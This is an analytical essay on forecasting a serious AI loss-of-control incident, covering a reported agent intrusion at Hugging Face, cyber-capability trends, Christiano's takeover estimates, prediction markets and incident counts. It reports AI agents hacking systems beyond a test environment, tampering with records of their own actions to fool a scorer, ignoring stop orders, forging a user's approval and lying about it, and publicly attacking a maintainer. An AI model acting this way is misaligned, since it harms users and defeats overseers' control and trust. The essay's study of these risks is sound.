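Thickstun seems right that this would be hard on a large scale. But a swarm doesn't have to move while its developer is unaware of it. OpenAI held Lee's leash throughout July, yet its agents ran on its own computers for 11 days after they returned to the internet. A swarm could also leave ordinary malicious software on hijacked machines and use the AI models, which need more computing power, only to direct it. The shortage of computing power is therefore a better reason to doubt that a swarm would persist after discovery than to doubt that it could do great damage before then.

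The other main objection is that the internet would be too hard to take over. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that it connects billions of devices through millions of routers, from different manufacturers and with different operating systems, and has no central point of control. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept could become reality.

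Notch's complaint about the passage in Amodei's essay is fair, because the passage skips every step in the list above. Misra's argument works well against a takeover of the "entire" internet, but less well against a smaller disaster. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an event doesn't have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster, and Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software providers. Something like this happened by accident in 2024, when, according to Gulf News, a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. The variety of routers didn't prevent the disruption, because so many organisations had installed the same product.

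Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, but told CBS News that they could in theory cut off a region by hacking a power station or by using an authorised person's credentials to shut it down. Such an event might well match what Curi's insiders predicted, though it would fall far short of what Amodei described.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, attributes the Hugging Face case to negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. If he is right, the risk could fall quickly, because companies can fix a badly isolated test environment much sooner than a model's goals. Amodei responds that similar though less severe incidents happened elsewhere in the industry, including at his own company, so it would be a mistake to treat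 the problem as one firm's failure. Several companies can be negligent at once, so this doesn't really answer Guerrero-Saade, but the spread of incidents does make it less likely that every company will have fixed the problem by next spring.

### How much can hacking skill grow in a year?

Amodei's claim about growth is the easiest part of his argument to check. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute reports that its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a quantity doubles every *d*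 months, then after *m* months it has grown by a factor of

growth = 2^(*m*/*d*)

To check whether its result depended on any single model, AISI left out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals and measured tasks that the models complete half the time. The study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019.

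| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026, fastest result with one model left out | 4.1 months | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |

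These multiples are large for a single year, but small compared with the difference in damage between the Hugging Face intrusion and Amodei's scenario. Suppose again that the Hugging Face clean-up cost $100 million, which is probably an overestimate, and that damage grows in proportion to the length of task an agent can complete. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, a similar swarm would do about $590 million of damage after a year. Reaching $200 billion would require a 2,000-fold increase, which would take about 11 doublings, or more than four years.

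Amodei's date therefore requires damage to grow much faster than task length. This is possible because damage can come in jumps. An agent that almost breaks into a major software supplier does no harm to the supplier's customers, while a slightly better one might reach all of them. Damage can also grow if a developer runs a swarm of 10,000 agents instead of 1,200. But no one can use the trend in task length to predict where the next jump is. AISI likewise writes that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

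The multiples could also be too low. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the newest models in AISI's analysis, did substantially better than both of its trends predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test couldn't measure its full ability. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which makes results comparable but holds the models back. The analysis doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol or the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face alongside it, so it can't confirm or refute Amodei's claim that progress has sped up since the summer.

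These tasks are easier than attacking a real bank. AISI has also built simulated company networks in which an agent must carry out a long attack. A later version of Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack on one of them in six of ten attempts. It finished another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. But the networks were small and undefended, and the agent started with a way in. The July agents got into Hugging Face, a real company that hadn't prepared its systems for them. That is stronger evidence than any of these scores, though it comes from only one company.

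### The insiders' version

Curi's insiders gave the same number of months, but they expect an event, while Amodei worries about a capability. Their prediction could also come true through misuse, whereas Amodei's scenario requires agents that misbehave on their own. Misuse can happen without a lab's tests failing, so the insiders' event should be more likely than Amodei's, even before accounting for its lower severity.

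Amodei's window, counted from publication, runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027, about four weeks earlier than the insiders'. If nothing has happened by 10 October 2027, the insiders were wrong. Amodei could still be right, because a swarm might have become capable in June without anyone running it, or a company might have caught it in time.

Curi doesn't report whether the insiders share the planners' expectation of a cyberattack on basic services. The article does say that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. But OpenAI, the only company that commented, told Curi that it works through a range of scenarios in its preparedness exercises and that these are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Curi links the word "inevitable" to Sabin's article, but nobody in that article calls an incident inevitable, and several security experts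 in it doubt Amodei's warning.

The insiders may not have reached their dates independently. They gave exactly the same range as Amodei, and they spoke to a news site that had covered his essay a few weeks before. People had been talking about a short deadline even earlier. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in August warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some insiders may have reached the same range from their own work, but others may have repeated a number that people around them were using.

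Expectations like these can also affect how people see ordinary failures. In November 2026, before either window had opened, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a technology contact suspected superintelligence, though Mullin himself was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. Where investigators or the companies gave a cause, it was mundane: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a lack of network capacity at Microsoft.

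### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

People at AI companies see models before the public does, so Amodei probably knows roughly what Anthropic's agents will be able to do next spring. But the prediction also depends on how well a power company or a telephone network would withstand an attack, and people who defend networks for a living, such as Notch, know more about that than he does. The doubts about Amodei's scenario come mostly from people with that kind of knowledge, and concern the defences and the computing power more than the pace of AI.

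Constant exposure to new models can also distort judgement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Anthropic employees who watch AI improve rapidly all day and spend their evenings and weekends discussing it with like-minded people. If colleagues have talked each other into the same view, their agreement adds little evidence. A vivid recent event can have a similar effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face breach the first that he had felt "viscerally". The shock may have corrected earlier complacency or made another such event seem closer than it is.

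Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that more senior employees are generally more worried. This may be because they know more, or because those who have been there longest were the most worried when they arrived. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, so the company may attract people who are already worried.

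The reporting adds another selection effect. Curi was writing about preparations for a disaster, and the people who know about such preparations are likely to be those who expect one. Employees who expect an uneventful year have little reason to call a journalist. Readers don't know how many people Curi asked, so they can't tell whether "many" means most of them.

Executives also have a financial interest in such warnings. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and is preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Investors can take a warning that next year's agents could take over the internet as a sign that the product is powerful. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes further and describes such warnings as a way to draw attention from harms that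 AI is already causing. Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown wouldn't obviously end Anthropic's lead, either. He argues that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Yet most companies don't advertise their products as dangerous. AlgorithmWatch itself observes that the nuclear industry always played down its risks, and an airline that predicted a crash within the year would soon lose passengers. Warnings may frighten customers and invite regulation, which gives executives a reason to understate what they believe. Amodei complains that people have responded to his company's warnings by accusing it of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

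The companies' interest in regulation is similarly mixed. Curi reports that executives see no chance of new rules passing now, but want to shape the laws that Washington turns to after a first catastrophe. They benefit if members of Congress believe that catastrophe is close. But in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York state assembly member Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company that expected a disaster within months and wanted to prevent it would seem to have reason to welcome auditors, although it might object to how a particular bill was written.

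Lawyers also affect what companies say in public. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its major risk factors. This is weak evidence of what its executives expect, because a company that leaves a risk out of a prospectus may face lawsuits if the harm occurs. OpenAI's statement to Curi is also weak evidence, for the opposite reason. If a company wrote that it considered a disaster inevitable and then caused one, the statement would be used against it in court.

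These motives don't show that the predictions are false, but they are a reason to give less weight to who is speaking and more to the argument. That is easier to do with Amodei than with people who gave a reporter only a date. Anonymity may have let the insiders speak more frankly than their employers would like, but it also means that none of them will have to explain their prediction if 2027 passes without a serious incident.

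## How do researchers, panels and markets arrive at a probability?

Curi's insiders gave only a date, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has given a date and a probability. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers want, and he helped invent a training method that made modern chatbots possible. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm, where he sits on the safety oversight committee.

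### Christiano's estimates

On the same day, Christiano (2026) warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He thinks people could permanently lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and that most people could then die. This would be far worse than the event Curi's insiders seem to expect. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, it would be Strict loss of control or close to it.

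The two figures together show how he spreads the risk over time. A 4% chance in the first year leaves a 96% chance of getting through it. If the chance of getting through all three years is 85%, and the second and third years are equally dangerous, the risk in each of those two years is

1 − √(0.85 / 0.96) ≈ 5.9%

The yearly risk therefore rises by about half after the first year, which fits his view that full automation of AI research could be months or several years away. But he was presumably rounding. If he had written 5% for the first year, the later years would come to 5.4% each, and the rise would almost disappear.

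Christiano gives two main reasons for concern. The first, which Amodei shares, is recursive self-improvement. Christiano thinks algorithms could improve more in the six months after AI research is fully automated than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second is that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He cites the recent incidents as evidence of this second danger.

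The argument does not support 4% over 2% or 10%. Christiano accepts this, and describes the figures as a way of stating his subjective beliefs. In November, in the first of three public Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he went further and said that there is no quantitative model for an AI takeover, and no reference class that would show whether its probability is 10% or 50% (the lecture is reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Insurers can price fire cover because many similar houses have burned down, but there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate.

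Researchers are trying to improve how they estimate these risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes loss-of-control risk assessment among its priorities. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment in high-stakes settings, but fully formalises only the last. Christiano's main worry involves automated research, so the part of the report closest to his forecast is not fully formalised.

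A formal model lets other people see which step they disagree with, whereas with Christiano's 4% they can only agree or disagree with the total. The model wouldn't necessarily give a more accurate number, because the result would still depend on guesses about each step, as it did in Amodei's scenario.

### What the estimates assume

Christiano's most quoted figure is much higher than 15%. He said in the first lecture that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to take the fastest path. But even with realistic policy responses, he called the risk "exceptionally high" and said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That last claim could be true even if the probability were below 50%, because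 an AI accident would only have to be more likely to kill them than any other single cause, such as cancer or heart disease.

The coin flip and the 15% can both be right, because the first assumes the fastest development and the second averages over everything that might happen. If the coin flip refers to the same three years, a 50% risk under the fastest development and a 15% risk overall mean that the fastest development has at most a 30% chance of happening, even if anything slower is safe. If slower development carries a 5% risk, the chance of the fastest development falls to about 22%. This is only a rough check, since he gave the two figures two months apart and may have changed his mind.

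The condition became weaker as other people repeated the claim. In his introduction to the lectures for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin describes a risk that is perhaps as high as 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions". EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) applies the figure to companies that fail to take proactive steps. A company that continues as it does today, with some monitoring and the occasional pause, adds no precautions, but it also isn't building AI in the fastest possible way. Readers of these versions could easily conclude that Christiano sees a 50% chance of AI takeover on the present course.

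Christiano's one-year figure also seemed to jump. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him on 16 November about the risk of takeover, Christiano replied that for the next year it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treated this comparison as an estimate of about 10%. But 4% is arguably also more like 10% than 1%, since 10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1. Christiano seems to use this kind of comparison to give only a rough size. In October he put his own research centre's chance of success at closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

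His estimate had probably still risen. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in his second lecture he put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, and described the data behind this as low-confidence. If all of the takeover risk depends on such an acceleration and nothing else changed, the one-year figure would also rise by a third, from 4% to about 5.3%, and the three-year figure from 15% to 20%. He would reach 10% for the first year only if he had also become more pessimistic about something else or expected the acceleration sooner.

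He told Patel that the risk would be "significantly more" than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, his two estimates together imply at least a 30% chance that superintelligence, once it exists, would take over before the year ends. Someone could therefore reject his forecast because they think superintelligence is further away or because they think people would keep control of it.

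### What changed his mind

Christiano's change of view is more informative than a warning from someone who has always expected imminent disaster. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In an older interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel called Christiano's timelines for advanced AI "relatively modest", at a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

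In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Christiano as saying that the most obvious way he has been wrong is that AI moved much faster than he expected. He may still be underestimating the speed, though a forecaster who has just been surprised may also overcorrect.

Two developments influenced him most. The first was how well AI systems did on research problems in mathematics and computer science. He said in the second lecture that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous ten years. He also cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of jobs that take a freelancer about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems did less than 2% of them acceptably, and he said the figure was now about 40%.

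The second was a report by METR on Anthropic, which he said was consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in pace over the last 6 to 12 months. METR researchers spent weeks at the company looking at private data they could not publish, so outsiders have to trust their interpretation. Mowshowitz thought the report was unsurprising because it agreed with the public benchmarks and with what people at the companies had been saying. If he is right, forecasters should have changed their estimates only slightly in response.

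All of this evidence concerns how capable AI is and how quickly it is improving. It is much less informative about whether agents would try to take over or whether people could stop them. On those questions, Christiano relies largely on the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of his lectures, the intrusion followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences. Wijk and colleagues found agents that tampered with the records of their own actions, but those agents were trying to fool a scorer.

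### From a takeover to a serious incident

A takeover is an extreme loss-of-control incident. If a definition of "serious incident" includes takeovers, a serious incident is at least as likely as a takeover in the same period. Under such a definition, anyone who accepts Christiano's 4% chance of a takeover between September 2026 and September 2027 must give a serious loss-of-control incident at least a 4% chance in that period.

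How far above 4% it should be depends on how many serious incidents stop short of a takeover:

P(serious incident) = P(takeover) / P(takeover, given a serious incident)

The chance of a serious incident that year is 8% if half of the possible futures with one also contain a takeover, and 20% if only a fifth do. Christiano hasn't published a figure for this share. A very sudden acceleration could produce a takeover with few lesser disasters beforehand, which would keep the probability of a serious incident close to that of a takeover.

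It seems more likely that the share is small. Christiano told Patel that an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but with a much more advanced model, could be hard for humanity to recover from. Mowshowitz, who broadly shares his fears, suspects that many people don't believe this, and lists several ways such an incident could end better. The agents might stop seeking control once they got their reward, or decide that continuing was too risky, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. Any of these outcomes could still cost several billion dollars, which would make it a serious incident by California's threshold but not a takeover.

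The lower limit doesn't hold if "first serious incident" means a warning shot, from which humanity recovers and learns, as some people will want it to. A takeover wouldn't count, so a warning shot could in principle be less likely than a takeover. The limit also applies only within one person's beliefs, so a network engineer who thinks a takeover has a one in 10,000 chance doesn't have to accept Christiano's 4% as a minimum.

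### How independent are the experts?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, is often quoted alongside Christiano. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within thirty years at 10% to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). If the risk is constant over time, that is 0.35% to 0.74% a year, or roughly 0.5% to 1.1% over 18 months. Extinction is a narrower event than takeover, since people could lose control of the world and survive.

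On 11 November 2026 Hinton spoke of a much shorter period. He told an audience that Christiano "sort of" says a takeover could happen in the next 18 months. He called this terrifying and said he planned to tell a group of government leaders. The 18-month horizon is Christiano's, and Hinton gave no probability for it. Three days later Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reported another warning, about what would happen if people can't control AI. That warning has no date, and because it is conditional, someone who thinks the chance of losing control is tiny could agree with it.

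Like Amodei's window, the 18 months at first referred to when AI would reach a certain capability. In October, Christiano told reporters there was a real chance that in "something like a six-to-18-month horizon" AI systems would be so capable that humanity would struggle to win a fight against them. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that by the second lecture he was applying the same 6 to 18 months to the risk of a takeover itself. He may think that a takeover could follow soon after the capability exists. But a politician who hears from Hinton that a takeover "could happen" within 18 months can't tell whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

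Other researchers' estimates are also moving with Christiano's. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, writes that he was already shortening his timelines when the podcast with Patel led him to shorten them further, and that Christiano's words carry considerable weight. Learning from someone who knows more is sensible, but if Christiano has overestimated how fast AI research is speeding up, Häggström and Hinton may now share part of his mistake. In that case, the concern of all three researchers is not much stronger evidence than Christiano's alone.

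Christiano's sources also overlap with other people's. He wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists Hjalmar Wijk as one of four people who wrote METR's report on Anthropic. Wijk also led the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Few outsiders get access to the companies' data, so the same names keep coming up. A forecaster who treats their findings as independent evidence will become too confident, even if the findings are correct.

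Researchers who follow the same news still disagree a good deal. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this isn't a huge difference and that society needs a plan either way. They disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, given that current ones mostly seem fairly nice.

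For a takeover forecast, the second disagreement could matter as much as the first. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance and thinks half of such explosions would end in takeover arrives at 10%, as does someone who gives it a 50% chance and thinks a fifth would. The table therefore lists what each number refers to.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
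| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% | All things considered |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% | All things considered |
| Christiano, lecture in November 2026 | AI takeover | Apparently 3 years | "Something like a coin flip" | Fastest possible development |
| Christiano to Patel, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | More like 10% than 1% | None stated |
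| Christiano to Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 1 year | "Maybe" one in three | Development doesn't slow |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | None stated |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | Over 50% | None stated |

None of these numbers is a forecast of the first serious incident. The closest is Christiano's 4%, and it gives only a minimum.

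### How a panel combines its members' views

Asking a panel of experts reduces reliance on any single researcher. The organisers first write a question that specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline, so that all the members understand it in the same way. Each member then gives a probability. Many organisers ask about several deadlines at once to expose careless answers. For example, a member who gives an incident a 30% chance by 2028 and a 20% chance by 2030 is being inconsistent, because any incident that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2030.

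Some panels use the Delphi method, in which members give their estimates, see each other's answers and reasons, usually without names, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with eminent members. The discussion can let someone who knows about power grids correct someone who knows about language models. But members may instead simply drift towards the average, which makes the panel look more certain than it should.

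The organisers also have to choose how to combine the answers. Suppose five experts give a serious incident next year a chance of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 13.6%, mostly because of the one 50% answer. A third method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability, which gives about 6%. A report could honestly give any of these three figures as the panel's estimate.

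If the most worried expert moves from 50% to 90%, the median stays at 5%, while the mean rises to 21.6% and the odds method gives about 9%. The median ignores the change, which is sensible if that expert is a crank but a mistake if she has just seen a dangerous model that the others haven't. A few people inside AI companies know things that most experts don't, so a median on its own could hide the most useful answer in the group. Organisers should publish the spread of answers with it.

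The choice of members can matter even more. If the organisers replace the expert who said 1% with a safety researcher who says 20%, the median doubles to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. A panel on loss of control needs both people who know how AI agents behave and people who defend networks. These groups can hold very different views, as the reactions to Amodei's essay showed, and there is no obviously correct mix of the two.

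Forecasters sometimes push a combined estimate further from 50%, reasoning that each expert has a different part of the evidence and would be more confident with all of it. This works only if the experts do have different evidence, because agreement among experts who relied on the same source adds little information.

Panel estimates are also no use for a question the panel wasn't asked. The 272 experts in the study by MIT researchers considered catastrophes far above California's thresholds. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* draws on a series of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about global catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, by 2100. It broadly agrees with the forecasts there, which attribute nearly half of the risk to AI. A forecaster could think a catastrophe of that size almost impossible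 and still expect a smaller incident soon, such as an AI agent shutting down a bank.

### What a market price means

Prediction markets get a probability from traders rather than a panel of experts. In the simplest kind, a share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the share costs $0.34, a trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects to gain $0.16 per share, so she buys, pushing the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% sells, pushing it down. People treat the price at which buying and selling balance as the market's probability, in this case 34%.

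A prediction market's price can differ from the probability that traders assign to an event. One reason is that a share that pays out in four years ties up money that could earn interest. If a trader can safely earn 4% a year elsewhere, a share that pays $1 if an event happens is worth only about 51 cents to her, even if she thinks the event is 60% likely. Traders also have almost no reason to push up the price of a share in an AI takeover, because they can't expect to enjoy their winnings afterward. A smaller disaster is easier to bet on because the market would survive it.

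The play-money market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, on Manifold, is about such a disaster. To count, a single event must cause $1 billion of damage, with each death counting as $10 million, so 100 deaths would be enough, as would 50 deaths and $500 million in losses. The event must also result directly from what an advanced AI system decided, did or produced. Ordinary software bugs don't count, and neither do most falls in share prices.

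The market covers much more than loss of control. The examples in its rules include the crash of an aircraft flown by AI, the collapse of a building that an AI designed and a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves. A disaster also counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, though that is plainly misuse, but not if the AI only helps with research. The market's creator decides unclear cases and has promised not to bet.

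In July 2025 the prices for an event by the end of each year from 2025 to 2030 ran from 15% to 71%. These are cumulative probabilities, so the figure for 2027 includes everything that might happen before then. To find the chance for a single year, given that nothing has happened yet, one divides the increase by the probability that was left:

yearly chance = (this year's price − last year's price) / (1 − last year's price)

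For 2026 this is (0.34 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 22%.

| By the end of | Price in July 2025 | Chance in that year, if nothing has happened before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | – |
| 2026 | 34% | 22% |
| 2027 | 45% | 17% |
| 2028 | 53% | 15% |
| 2029 | 55% | 4% |
| 2030 | 71% | 36% |

The market's prices make 2030 look eight times as dangerous as 2029, probably because few people were trading. It is hard to think of a reason why the danger itself would rise so much. The largest sum listed for the market is 3,945 in Manifold's currency, less than four new users together receive for joining. With so little at stake, one person betting on 2030 can move its price, and nobody may bother to correct the price for 2029. If the 2029 price had been 62% instead of 55%, the implied risks for 2029 and 2030 would have been 19% and 24%, and the pattern would look ordinary.

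The early and late prices are probably more informative than the steps between them. A constant chance of about 19% a year would raise the cumulative probability from 15% at the end of 2025 to 71% at the end of 2030. That annual risk is substantial, but well short of the insiders' belief that a major event "will" occur within a year. The traders set these prices a year before the Hugging Face intrusion. Someone who thinks agents have become more dangerous since then would have reason to estimate a higher probability, though perhaps not by much, because the market always included aircraft, buildings and chatbots.

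The market's probability is a rough upper limit, because its rules cover many kinds of AI disaster, including nearly every loss-of-control incident that does $1 billion of damage. Someone who accepted both Christiano's 4% and the market's 17% for 2027 would put the probability of a loss-of-control incident of that size between the two, allowing for the slightly different dates. The true figure could lie outside this range, because the 4% is one man's judgement and the 17% comes from a handful of people betting play money.

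## How can past incidents be turned into a probability?

A probability based on counted incidents would be easier to check than Christiano's estimate or Manifold's prices. To calculate it, a forecaster needs to know how often agents exceed their limits, how many opportunities they have to do so, and how often the result is serious. Here, "serious" means harm above California's thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. No known loss-of-control incident has come near either threshold.

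### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Its entries are numbered up to at least 1697. That entry concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a network of licence-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing. Because the database includes cases like this, in which the system worked as intended, we can learn very little from its size about how often AI systems exceed their limits.

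The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents that builds its entries from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One story about many incidents can therefore become a single entry. For example, the entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers a study of nearly 700 cases, and *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 cases in one month.

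Both stories came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank whose Loss of Control Observatory comes closest to counting the right kind of incident. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chat. They found about 3.4 million posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then gave each of the remaining 183,420 a score out of 9 for how convincingly it showed scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or related behaviour. After dropping posts that scored below 5, merging duplicates and removing tests, the researchers had 698 incidents.

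In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated orders to stop. In another, Claude wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched it, and then claimed that the user had written the message.

This is almost a count of loss-of-control incidents, but the researchers told the scoring model to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, so many malfunctions are missing. They also included chatbots that made up results, which is deceptive but doesn't clearly cross a limit anyone had set.

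The total also depends heavily on the minimum score. The minimum of 5 gave 698 incidents. A minimum of 6 would have left 182, and a minimum of 7 only 30. The one incident that scored 8 involved an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

By late August, the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). Its collection barely overlaps with Bouke's, which consists almost entirely of the kind of test cases the Observatory tries to remove. Even the Hugging Face intrusion doesn't belong in the Observatory's count.

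Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, counted websites instead. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company found OpenAI agents had accessed data from 55 sites, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was public, but the agents also looked for exposed configuration files and tried to create accounts. The number of incidents is unclear because one agent may have visited several sites and several agents may have visited the same one.

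| Source of the count | Count | Period | What one entry is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 | October 2025 to March 2026 | A credible case that someone posted on X | Tests, and cases nobody posted |
| The same Observatory, as reported by Eastern Eye | Over 1,600 | January to August 2026 | As above | As above |
| Bouke | 22 | January 2025 to September 2026 | A case documented by a developer, tester or public body | Cases that only users reported |
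| Asymmetric Security, as reported by Smalley | 55 | March to September 2026 | A website that OpenAI agents accessed | Other companies' agents |

### Why the counts rise

The Observatory's count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were simply talking more about the subject. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more talk can explain only part of the increase.

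Several other things affect the count:

recorded incidents = agents at work × incidents per agent × share that people report × share that the method catches

If reporting grew 1.7 times and the number of agents at work tripled, the count would rise about 5.1 times even if each agent behaved as before. The researchers accept that heavier use of agents and greater attention to good evidence may explain part of the rise. Forecasters should still account for growth in use, because more agents mean more chances for a disaster, but this growth isn't evidence that agents are becoming harder to control.

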